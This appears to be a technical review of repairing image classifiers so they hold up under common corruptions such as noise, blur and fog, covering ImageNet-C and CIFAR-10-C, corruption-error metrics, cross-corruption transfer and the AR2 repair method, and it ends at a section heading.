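# Repairing a model's robustness to corrupted data without losing clean accuracy

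## Corrupted inputs and what a repair has to achieve

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled photographs, and a good one makes few mistakes on new photographs of similar quality. Pictures from everyday use are often worse, because poor light makes them grainy or a moving camera blurs them. The network's accuracy can then collapse, even though a person can still easily tell what the picture shows. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that models of that time had an error rate of 22% on the usual test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 64% on degraded copies of them.

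One response is to train a more robust model from the start. Another, which software engineering researchers had taken up by 2020, is to take a model already in use and a small collection of degraded pictures it got wrong, and change the model so that it gets such pictures right. Researchers call this repair, by analogy with fixing a bug. The analogy is loose because a network has no faulty line of code to correct, and a change that corrects the answer on one picture can alter the answers on thousands of others.

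### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is a non-malicious degradation of an input, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, that leaves the correct label unchanged. An adversarial perturbation does not change the correct label either, but an attacker computes it to fool a particular classifier, and it is usually small.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas. Let f be the classifier, x an image with correct label y, and c a corruption drawn from a set C according to how often each one occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy on corrupted images:

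average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness is the accuracy under the most damaging added pattern δ whose size stays below a small budget b:

minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Corruption robustness measures how a model does on average, while adversarial robustness measures how it does in the worst case. This makes repair more promising for corruptions than for attacks. A repaired model that handles 90% of foggy pictures will keep handling about 90% of them, whereas an attacker could search for the other 10%.

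The average depends on the mix of corruptions. The standard benchmarks weight every type equally, but a camera on a harbour wall records a lot of fog and probably no zoom blur.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on repair comes from four test collections that Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying corruption functions to existing test images. The largest, ImageNet-C, contains 15 types of corruption in four families:

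- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors);
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation (stretching or squeezing small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Tiny-ImageNet-C is intermediate in size, with 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. Repair studies rely on CIFAR-10-C because experiments on it are quick. According to the dataset record *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), its files contain the 10,000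 test images five times for each corruption, in order from severity 1 to severity 5.

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the 15 corruptions for testing only. They discouraged training on them because a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is, and they supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. Repair is hard to reconcile with that rule because it needs examples of the corruption it is supposed to fix. Studies either take their failures from the corrupted test images or apply the same corruption functions to the training images. Taking failures from the test images also risks test leakage, where information about the test reaches the model during repair and inflates its score.

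The assumption that an image keeps its label after corruption becomes less reliable as severity rises. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5, following earlier work in its field. Accuracies from the two papers are therefore not comparable, although both are labeled ImageNet-C.

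The benchmarks are still in standard use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on robust training in general, reports results on ImageNet-C and two newer collections, one with 10 further corruptions and one with 12 that imitate three-dimensional effects. But a good score no longer means the same thing for large models. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that images scraped from the web already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression, so a model trained on them has seen most of the 15 corruptions before the test. The paper tested 58 models on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes and found that scores had levelled off, while scores on six artificial distortions designed for the paper still varied widely. This objection is much weaker for networks trained only on clean CIFAR or ImageNet pictures, which most repair studies start from.

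### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so raw error rates do not compare well across types. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference model, AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E(s) for the share of images that the tested model gets wrong at severity s, and A(s) for AlexNet's share. The corruption error (CE) for one type of corruption is

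CE = [E(1) + E(2) + E(3) + E(4) + E(5)] / [A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + A(4) + A(5)]

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the plain average of the 15 CE values. Authors usually print both as percentages. Lower is better, and 100 means as bad as AlexNet.

Suppose a model gets 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of images wrong at the five severities of fog, and the reference model gets 50, 70, 85, 95 and 100% wrong. The sums are 200 and 400, so the model's CE for fog is 50%. If its CE for snow is 90%, its mCE over the two corruptions is 70%. Neither score gives the model's actual error on foggy images, which averages 40% over the five severities.

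Converting back to actual error requires AlexNet's error rates, which Hendrycks and Dietterich give in an appendix. The table applies them to ResNet-50, a widely used network with a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7%. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Family | Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 80 | 71 |
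| Noise | Shot | 89.4 | 82 | 73 |
| Noise | Impulse | 92.3 | 83 | 77 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 75 | 62 |
| Blur | Glass | 82.6 | 89 | 74 |
| Blur | Motion | 78.6 | 78 | 61 |
| Blur | Zoom | 79.8 | 80 | 64 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 |
| Digital | Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 55 |
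| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 |
| Digital | JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 47 |

Because CE is a ratio, it doesn't show how many images a model gets wrong. ResNet-50 has about the same error rate on fog and elastic transformation, yet its CE values for them are 19 points apart. CE can also improve substantially while the model still gets most images wrong. *AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025), a repair method for simulated corruptions, lowers a ResNet-50's CE on Gaussian noise from 77.5 to 64.2. If the reference model is AlexNet, as is conventional, the error rate fell from about 69% to about 57%.

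Relative CE subtracts each model's clean error before taking the ratio to AlexNet, so it measures how much error the corruption adds. Gaussian noise adds about 47 points to ResNet-50's error (71 − 23.9) and about 45 to AlexNet's (88.6 − 43.5). The ratio is 104%, so by this measure ResNet-50 was slightly more fragile than AlexNet, and its better CE came from its better overall accuracy. A repair that raises accuracy on clean and corrupted inputs alike can also improve CE without reducing the error that corruption adds.

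On the CIFAR collections, the convention is instead to report the plain average error, with no reference model, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in *AugMix*. Not every paper follows this convention. Zhang and colleagues report a CE of 186 on CIFAR-10-C for an unrepaired network under Gaussian noise. An average error rate cannot exceed 100%, so their figures must be scaled in some way and cannot be compared directly with those from *AugMix*.

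### The repair task

The usual formulation of the task comes from DeepRepair, which applies the style of the failures to clean training images. *DARTSRepair* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2022) restates it for a method that searches for a better network architecture. In slightly simplified notation, it is as follows.

Let f be a network trained on a set D of clean images, and let T be the clean test set. Applying a corruption c to T gives a corrupted test set T(c). The images in T(c) that f gets wrong are its failures, F(c). Someone collects and labels a small part of F(c), the failure set S, often 1,000 images. A repair takes f, S and, where it is available, D, and returns a new network f′. Four test sets then show what the repair did:

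- the held-out failures, meaning F(c) without S, on which f scores 0% by construction;
- the whole of T(c), including the corrupted images that f already got right;
- T(c′) for every other corruption c′;
- the clean test set T.

Ren and colleagues want f′ to generalise to similar corruption "while not harming" accuracy on clean images and on other corruptions. That phrase doesn't specify how much accuracy a repair can lose on those images for a given gain on the target corruption. Whether gaining twenty points in fog is worth losing half a point of clean accuracy depends on how often fog occurs, and repair papers mostly leave that judgement to the reader.

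A preliminary experiment in *DARTSRepair* illustrates why the first two test sets are both needed. It started from a CIFAR-10 network with 96.26% accuracy on clean images and 32.58% under Gaussian noise. Ren and colleagues used 1,000 of its failures to choose a new architecture, then trained the new network on clean images only. The new network got 14.06% of the held-out failures right, where the old one had got none. About two thirds of the noisy images had been failures, so a gain of that size should have raised accuracy on the whole noisy test set by more than nine points. Accuracy rose only from 32.58% to 33.06%, so the new network must have misclassified more than a quarter of the noisy images that the old one had got right.

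This isn't specific to architecture search. Any two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so a replacement that is no more robust than the original will still score above zero on the original's failures. A higher score on the held-out failures is weak evidence of better robustness unless the score on all inputs with that corruption also rises.

Two related fields have a similar goal to repair but use different methods. General robust training prepares a model for corruptions it has not encountered, without using any record of its failures. *AugMix* is the usual example, and *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) is a recent one. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model as unlabelled inputs arrive, whereas a repair learns from labelled failures and is finished before the next input arrives.

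### Why a small failure set is hard to learn from

The obvious repair is fine-tuning, which means training the existing network further on the failures. *PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a repair method, describes two ways this can go wrong. The network may overfit by learning irrelevant details of the few failures it sees, or underfit by continuing to fit its original training data and neglecting the failures.

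Overfitting is to be expected with so few images. A failure set of 1,000 images over ten classes has about 100 per class, and a modern network has far more parameters than it needs to memorise them. It can reach zero error on the set by learning, for example, that one particular grainy picture shows a frog, while learning little about graininess. Training on the failures alone also does nothing to preserve the network's old abilities, because no clean image contributes to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

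Adding the original training data helps preserve clean accuracy but weakens the training signal from the failures. With 50,000 clean images and 1,000 failures, the failures make up just under 2% of the mixture. A training step that averages the loss over 128 random images will include two or three of them on average.

In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* (2020), Ren, Yu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on failures with and without the original training data. They degraded the CIFAR-10 test images with a fixed random blend of rotation, contrast adjustment and solarisation (inverting the brighter pixels), and collected the images that a trained network then got wrong. They used 1,000 of these as the failure set for fine-tuning and tested on the rest. Fine-tuning on the failure set alone fixed only 13.7% of the held-out failures, and adding the 50,000 training images increased this to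 only 15.4%. They reported no accuracy on clean images for this experiment, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning reduced it.

Clean images do not always outweigh the failures. In *DARTSRepair*, Ren and colleagues also added 1,000 randomly chosen Gaussian noise failures to the data on which they retrained the network's weights. Accuracy on the held-out failures was 82.9%, compared with 17.1% when the failures influenced only the choice of architecture. This result was very different from that of the 2020 experiment, which used the same proportions.

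Several things could explain the gap. Gaussian noise looks much the same in every picture, so a network may learn it well from 1,000 examples, while a blend that includes rotation changes the shapes in the picture. The networks also differed, and *DARTSRepair* retrained its network, whereas the earlier study fine-tuned an existing one. The two papers do not separate these causes, so it seems safest to treat drowning as a risk that varies with the corruption and the training procedure, and to distrust any argument that rests on the 2% alone.

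### Three situations that call for different repairs

How serious these problems are depends on what is available to the person doing the repair. Published methods differ considerably in what they assume is available, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from this difference.

In the hardest version of the problem, only a few failures are available. The model is in use, something about the camera or the weather has changed, and nobody can write a function that reproduces the effect. Fang and colleagues imagine engineers labelling a small number of failures by hand from a stream of unlabelled inputs. Ren and colleagues, in *DARTSRepair*, stress that the corruption is unknown in advance, whereas general work on robustness can draw on large collections of degraded examples. Their experiments imitate this scarcity by taking a corruption from the benchmark and using only 1,000 of the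 about 30,000 images on which the original network fails for the repair.

Repair is much easier when the corruption can be simulated at will. Someone who knows that the problem is Gaussian noise can add it to every training image and keep the existing labels. Zhang and colleagues work this way. For the CIFAR datasets, they generate fresh corrupted copies throughout the repair, always at severity 3, and then test at all five severities. For ImageNet, they make one corrupted copy of each training image and reuse it. With 50,000 or more labelled examples of a corruption, memorising a handful of failures is no longer the main worry. The open questions are whether the gain transfers to other corruptions and how much accuracy the model loses on clean images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs representative corrupted data, which may limit its use against previously unseen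 corruptions. It also produces a separate network for each corruption.

Sometimes the original training data are no longer available, for example because a company bought the network without the training images or had to delete them. Clean training images then cannot be mixed into the repair, and *DeepPatch* reports that retraining on corrupted images alone can significantly reduce accuracy on clean ones. Its method therefore keeps the original network for clean inputs and sends only corrupted inputs to the retrained copy.

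## Experiments that train on one simulated corruption and test on the others

A repair based on 1,000 failures can fall short because the examples are too few or because they all show the same corruption. Simulation helps separate these two causes. If a network trained on plenty of simulated noise still fails on fog, the problem is a lack of transfer. Few of these experiments were designed to repair a model, and some train a new network from scratch, but they indicate how much transfer a repair might achieve.

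### Two experiments with opposite results

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well networks and human volunteers classified degraded ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. They trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of eight corruptions, including low contrast, blur, rotation and two kinds of noise. Each network was far more accurate than the volunteers on the corruption it was trained on. On other corruptions, the training improved accuracy slightly in a few cases and reduced it in others.

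Transfer failed even between the two kinds of noise. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. They look much alike to a person, yet a network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other. Training on more corruptions did not solve the problem. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on everything except one kind of noise, it classified 11 to 14% of images with that noise correctly, while a network trained only on that noise classified more than 70% correctly.

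Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reported that training on noise transferred substantially to other corruptions. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Three of the 15 corruptions are noise, so part of this gain is unsurprising, but accuracy on the other 12 also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Among the corruptions, accuracy fell only on fog, by about two points. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

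### What separates them

Rusak and colleagues suggest that severity explains the difference, since the earlier study used far stronger noise. Half of its eight salt-and-pepper levels replaced at least 50% of the pixels, and it added uniform noise to images already converted to greyscale and reduced to 30% contrast. When so little of the image is left, a network may do best by learning the exact statistics of one kind of noise, which would not help it with another. But severity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a σ of 0.5 is also strong, given that Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C only goes up to 0.38.

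Whether training starts from a pretrained network and what share of the images are clean probably matter as well. In 2019, Ford and colleagues trained a different network, InceptionV3, from scratch with Gaussian noise on every image, varying the strength between zero and 0.4. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by about four points. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of network with noise of σ = 0.4 on half of the images, and it gained about eight points. With ResNet-50, they also found that training from scratch gave worse results than fine-tuning. This is encouraging for repair, which starts from a trained network.

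Later work contradicts the near-chance scores of networks trained on one kind of noise and tested on another. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* reports that a network trained on Gaussian noise generalised well to salt-and-pepper noise. The paper also notes that Geirhos and colleagues used the same photographs for training and testing. That may have inflated each network's score on the corruption it was trained on, but it does not explain the lack of transfer. In the experiment by Rusak and colleagues, accuracy on impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 57% without any impulse noise in training. The 2018 result therefore looks like a product of its extreme settings. No study has varied these settings one at a time, so how much each contributed is unclear.

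The best noise strength depends on whether the goal is accuracy on that noise or transfer to other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues also fine-tuned a network on a mixture of the five noise strengths that ImageNet-C uses. Its accuracy was 67% on Gaussian noise, compared with 58% for the network trained at σ = 0.5, but only 45.2% on the 12 corruptions other than noise, compared with 47.1%. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) also found that matching the training level to the test level improves accuracy on the target corruption. It varied the two levels separately, and accuracy at each test level was highest when the training level was about the same.

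Corrupting a modest share of the training images can recover much of the accuracy lost to that corruption. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), a network trained only on sharp images classified about 20% of strongly blurred images correctly. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to more than 80%. As the blurred share grew, clean accuracy stayed around 92% if the training blur was mild but fell substantially if it was strong.

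### The frequency account

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why training on noise helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine texture and grain. Most of the energy in natural photographs is at low frequencies, but networks can use both. When Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures, accuracy stayed above 30% when only blobs of colour remained and reached 50% on high-frequency detail that is almost invisible to people.

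The same transform can describe a corruption. Let X be the image and C(X) its corrupted version, so that C(X) − X is what the corruption changed. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, which makes it a high-frequency corruption by comparison with a photograph. Blur mostly removes fine detail, so its changes are also weighted towards high frequencies. Lowering the contrast is different. It moves every pixel towards the image's average brightness m by some factor a:

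C(X) = m + a(X − m), so C(X) − X = (a − 1)(X − m)

The change is a scaled copy of the picture, so, like the picture, it is concentrated in low frequencies. Fog adds a smooth haze over the scene, which is also mostly a low-frequency change.

Training on noise probably makes a network rely on low frequencies and become insensitive to high ones. A photograph has little energy at high frequencies, so noise obscures the fine detail first and leaves the broad areas readable. The network should therefore do better on any corruption that damages fine detail, but worse on fog and reduced contrast, which alter the low frequencies it now depends on.

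Yin and colleagues tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time, at a fixed strength, to CIFAR-10 test images and recording the error for each frequency. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained with Gaussian noise was much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest. They also placed a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network, which should make it rely more on low frequencies without noise training. Accuracy on frosted glass blur rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast.

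The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy networks gained or lost through training with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet | Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Shot noise | +32 | +25 | +25 |
| Impulse noise | +33 | +26 | +29 |
| Glass blur | +11 | +10 | +24 |
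| Pixelation | +10 | +3 | +17 |
| JPEG | +9 | +4 | +11 |
| Defocus blur | +8 | +3 | −1 |
| Zoom blur | +6 | 0 | +1 |
| Elastic | +5 | +4 | −2 |
| Brightness | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Contrast | 0 | −9 | −25 |
| Fog | −2 | −10 | −18 |

The order of gains and losses is much the same in all three columns, as the frequency account predicts, but the size of the losses is not. Both ImageNet columns come from a ResNet-50 and noise of broadly similar strength, yet fog and contrast cost Yin and colleagues nine or ten points and Rusak and colleagues two at most. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image. The clean half of each batch in the other experiment gave the network a reason to keep using high frequencies, and this may be why it lost so little. (The test images also differed slightly, because Rusak and colleagues used the stored, JPEG-compressed files of ImageNet-C.)

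In the CIFAR-10 column, the size of the improvement also depends on the measure. Average accuracy over all corruptions rose from 77% to 83%, but the mCE was 98. Yin and colleagues computed it with their own ordinary network as the reference, so 100 means no change. Error nearly tripled on fog, from 10% to 28%, and rose from 18% to 43% on contrast. These increases weigh heavily in the mCE because it divides each error by the reference network's error, which was small for both corruptions.

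Training on one corruption does not always protect a model against another with a similar frequency spectrum. Training on high-frequency noise can protect against high-frequency corruptions, but the same approach failed for fog, which is mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, and its accuracy on the benchmark's fog images got worse at every severity, dropping from 74% to 46% at severity 5. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which matter less in photographs, but loses too much information if it ignores low ones.

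Recent work supports the idea that fog does its damage at low frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied tasks in which texture distinguishes the classes. Networks trained on these tasks still relied on low-frequency cues, and mild fog cut their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing low-frequency components improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. *FastDINOv2* (2025) also grouped corruptions by frequency and reported the opposite trade-off to noise training. Its low-frequency training schedule made a model more robust to fog, frost, brightness and contrast, but more sensitive to high-frequency corruptions.

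More varied training data weakens the trade-off. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast operations. Accuracy improved on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C except pixelation. In another experiment, they held out one corruption at a time and trained on all the others at the same severity. Accuracy on held-out impulse noise was 90%, compared with 54% for an ordinary network. The gains were smaller for contrast, from 82% to 90%, and for fog, from 90% to 91%. The training mixture included shot and speckle noise, which are similar to impulse noise, but it may have included nothing similar enough to fog.

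### Similarity and overlap between corruptions

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) directly measured how closely training augmentations resemble test corruptions. They had noticed that training with overlaid, shifted copies of an image, which look like blur, improved accuracy on motion blur even though no blur was applied.

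Their measure uses the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, which turns each image x into a list of numbers g(x). A transformation t, whether an augmentation or a corruption, then has a position

f(t) = average over x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

which is the average shift that t causes in those numbers. To compare an augmentation scheme with a corruption, Mintun and colleagues draw many sample transformations from the scheme and take the one that lands nearest to the corruption's average position:

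minimal sample distance = minimum over sampled a of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

An experiment that trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur led to the choice of the nearest sample over the average of all samples. The error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero, so a few similar examples were enough even when the rest were very different.

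To test whether the distance predicts error, Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all 512 subsets of nine simple operations, such as rotation and solarisation. Smaller distances went with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because images already vary so much in brightness.

If robustness gains depend on how closely the test corruptions resemble the training augmentation, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues generated 30 new corruptions and kept the ten most dissimilar to ImageNet-C, adjusting their severity so that an ordinary network's error was about the same on both sets. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of each training image, reduced the average error from 58.1% to 49.3% on ImageNet-C, but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new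 corruptions. All the other augmentation methods they tested also did worse on the new set, though AugMix kept more than half of its advantage. Five models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different architecture, showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions were not harder in general.

This bears directly on repair. A network repaired for noise will look broadly robust on a benchmark that contains many corruptions similar to noise, and Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, found that ImageNet-C is such a benchmark. They express robustness as the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps under a corruption, R = (corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy). They then train three networks that are identical except for their data: one on clean images only, one with corruption 1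 added to half of each batch, and one with corruption 2 added in the same way. The overlap of the two corruptions is the average of two ratios, with negative results set to zero:

- the gain in R on corruption 2 from training on corruption 1, divided by the gain from training on corruption 2 itself;
- the gain in R on corruption 1 from training on corruption 2, divided by the gain from training on corruption 1 itself.

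Suppose training on noise raises R under blur from 0.5 to 0.6, while training on blur raises it to 0.9. The first ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If training on blur raises R under noise half as much as training on noise does, the second ratio is 0.5, and the overlap is the mean of the two, 0.375. An overlap of 1 means that either corruption can fully replace the other in training.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped significantly with one another, in nearly the same pattern for two architectures. Eight of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions contribute most to the total overlap: the three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur and pixelation. Laugros and colleagues checked four published robust models, and each had improved more on these eight than on the other seven. One of Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained networks reduced mean corruption error by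 21 points on the eight and by 5 on the seven. The same network did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on two corruptions that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C, a blank border around the image and a blank square covering part of it.

For someone planning a repair, the overlap score has two weaknesses. It averages both directions, so it can't show that training on A helps with B more than training on B helps with A. It also sets negative values to zero, which hides harm, so a harmful pair such as noise and fog can score the same as an unrelated pair. The score is better suited to its main purpose of choosing corruptions for a benchmark. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses it to build its benchmarks.

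The most recent direct test showed even less transfer than these overlaps would suggest. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Despite the title, they used ordinary Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise. They applied these to 10,000 ImageNet validation images, which is closer to the scale of a repair than the full training sets of the earlier studies. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, and fine-tuning on noise showed the same trend. Training on either corruption barely changed accuracy on the other or on clean images.

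Rusak and colleagues had found that training on noise gave a gain of eight points on defocus blur, so the two studies disagree. Gao and colleagues trained for at most ten passes over a much smaller set, with weaker noise, and their transformer had learned from more images than a standard ResNet-50. Any of these could explain the difference. Gao and colleagues' test sets also held only 1,000 images, too few to detect a transfer of one or two points reliably. After fine-tuning, the correct class emerged at an earlier layer of their networks, but the internal features that an image shared with its corrupted copy had hardly changed. If fine-tuning mainly changed how the network used its existing features under one kind of corruption, weak transfer would be expected.

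### AR2: aligning the network's attention

Studies like these usually report transfer for one or two training corruptions. Zhang and colleagues (2025) used their method, AR2, to repair a separate network for each of the 15 corruptions, and reported transfer for all of them.

The method relies on class activation maps, which show how strongly each part of an image counts towards a given class. The last convolutional layer of the network produces a number of channels, each a small grid f_k(x) that responds to some visual feature. The final layer assigns each channel k a weight w_k^c for class c. The map for class c is the weighted sum

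M_c(x) = sum over k of w_k^c · f_k(x)

The map for "dog" is normally brightest on the dog in a clean picture. Zhang and colleagues observed that corruption shifts the bright area or breaks it up, and that such shifts are associated with wrong answers. They hypothesize that moving the map back will also restore the correct answer.

AR2 keeps two copies of the network, a frozen original with weights θ₀ and a copy under repair with weights θ. For a clean image x and its corrupted version x′, it minimises

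L = sum over c of [ MSE( M_c(x; θ), M_c(x; θ₀) ) + α · MSE( M_c(x′; θ), M_c(x; θ₀) ) ]

MSE is the mean squared difference between two maps. The first term keeps the repaired network's map for the clean image close to the original network's map. The second pulls the repaired network's map for the corrupted image towards the same target. α sets the balance between the two terms (1 for the CIFAR datasets, 0.8 for ImageNet). The sum covers the classes that rank highest for either version of the image, the top three for CIFAR and the top five for ImageNet. Matching the clean and corrupted maps to each other, without a fixed target, gave less robust networks.

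The alignment step changes only the convolutional layers, and its loss contains no labels, so the maps can align while accuracy falls. AR2 therefore alternates this step with ordinary fine-tuning on labelled clean and corrupted images. On the CIFAR datasets, it repeats a cycle of one alignment step and one fine-tuning step 30 times. On ImageNet, it repeats a cycle of two alignment steps and one fine-tuning step ten times. Because AR2 trains only at severity 3, results at the other four severities show whether a repair also works on weaker and stronger versions of the same corruption.

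| Dataset | Original mCE | AugMix mCE | AR2 mCE | Original clean error (%) | AR2 clean error, 15 networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 42.5 | 30.4 | 8.6 | 6.1 to 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.2 | 61.4 | 48.7 | 27.4 | 26.0 to 27.6 |
| ImageNet | 76.4 | 64.1 | 54.0 | 23.9 | 23.8 to 24.5 |

On ImageNet, 14 of the 15 repaired networks have a higher error rate on clean images than the original network, by at most 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, all 15 have a lower error rate than the original.

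The gains on ImageNet-C vary a lot by corruption. CE fell from 78.2 to 41.7 on snow and from 80.1 to 44.4 on zoom blur, but only from 74.9 to 71.5 on defocus blur. AR2 is also weak on noise. Its specialist for Gaussian noise has a CE of 64.2 on that noise, whereas the ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned at σ = 0.5 reached 46, and the one they fine-tuned with mixed strengths reached 37. Severity 3 corresponds to a σ of only 0.18, and AR2 reuses a single noisy copy of each ImageNet image. Either could be limiting its performance. So aligning the maps is not clearly better than plain fine-tuning with well-chosen noise, and Zhang and colleagues' evidence that it is better comes from a comparison with a weak fine-tuning baseline.

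The AugMix and AR2 scores in the table are not directly comparable. AugMix is a single network trained on none of the 15 corruptions, while AR2's mCE pools 15 networks, each tested only on the corruption it was trained on. Achieving AR2's score in use would require identifying the corruption in each incoming image and choosing the matching network. A single AR2 network could have a much higher (worse) mCE. For example, if the repair for snow left the other 14 corruptions unchanged, that network's mCE would be 76.4 − (78.2 − 41.7)/15, or about 74, well above AugMix's 64.1.

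General training methods have also improved since AugMix. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Its average error on corrupted images, about 6.5%, equals the average error of AR2's repaired networks on clean images. The two methods can't be ranked from these figures because the networks and training data differ, but AugMix is no longer a strong baseline on CIFAR-10.

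The transfer matrices show how far an AR2 repair for one corruption carries over to the others. Each matrix has one column per repaired network and one row per test corruption. The 15 diagonal entries are the target results that make up AR2's mCE, and the other 210 measure transfer. On CIFAR-10-C, CE rose in only 7 of those 210 entries, by at most 6.8 points, and fell by more than 20 points in many others. Six of the seven increases came from the repair for contrast and one from the repair for fog. Yin and colleagues describe these two as the typical low-frequency corruptions. If noise training makes a network depend on low frequencies, a repair for contrast or fog could plausibly make it depend more on high frequencies and leave it more vulnerable to high-frequency corruptions.

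On ImageNet-C, 72 of the 210 entries got worse, though by only 0.84 points of CE on average. The difference from CIFAR-10-C may be due more to the original networks than to transfer. Every repair on CIFAR-10 also reduced the clean error, which suggests that the original network could still improve with any further training. Part of the gain on other corruptions could have come from that. Training the original network for the same number of extra steps on clean images alone would show how much.

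The ImageNet network had no such slack, and its clean error rose by about 0.4 points on average. Since AlexNet's error over the 15 corruptions averages 79%, a 0.84 increase in CE is roughly 0.7 points of actual error. Much of the added error on other corruptions may therefore be the same slight loss of accuracy seen on clean images. The other 138 entries improved or stayed the same, which is good evidence that AR2's repairs rarely do much harm elsewhere but doesn't show how much they help.

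## Using failures to steer data augmentation

AR2 works only on corruptions that someone can simulate. When only a small set of failures is available, an alternative to fine-tuning on them is data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its clean images. Clean images are plentiful, and the failures only have to guide the choice of alterations. FSGMix and DeepRepair, two repair methods from 2020, take this approach. Both extend AugMix, which picks its alterations at random, so comparing them with AugMix should indicate how much the failures help.

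### AugMix

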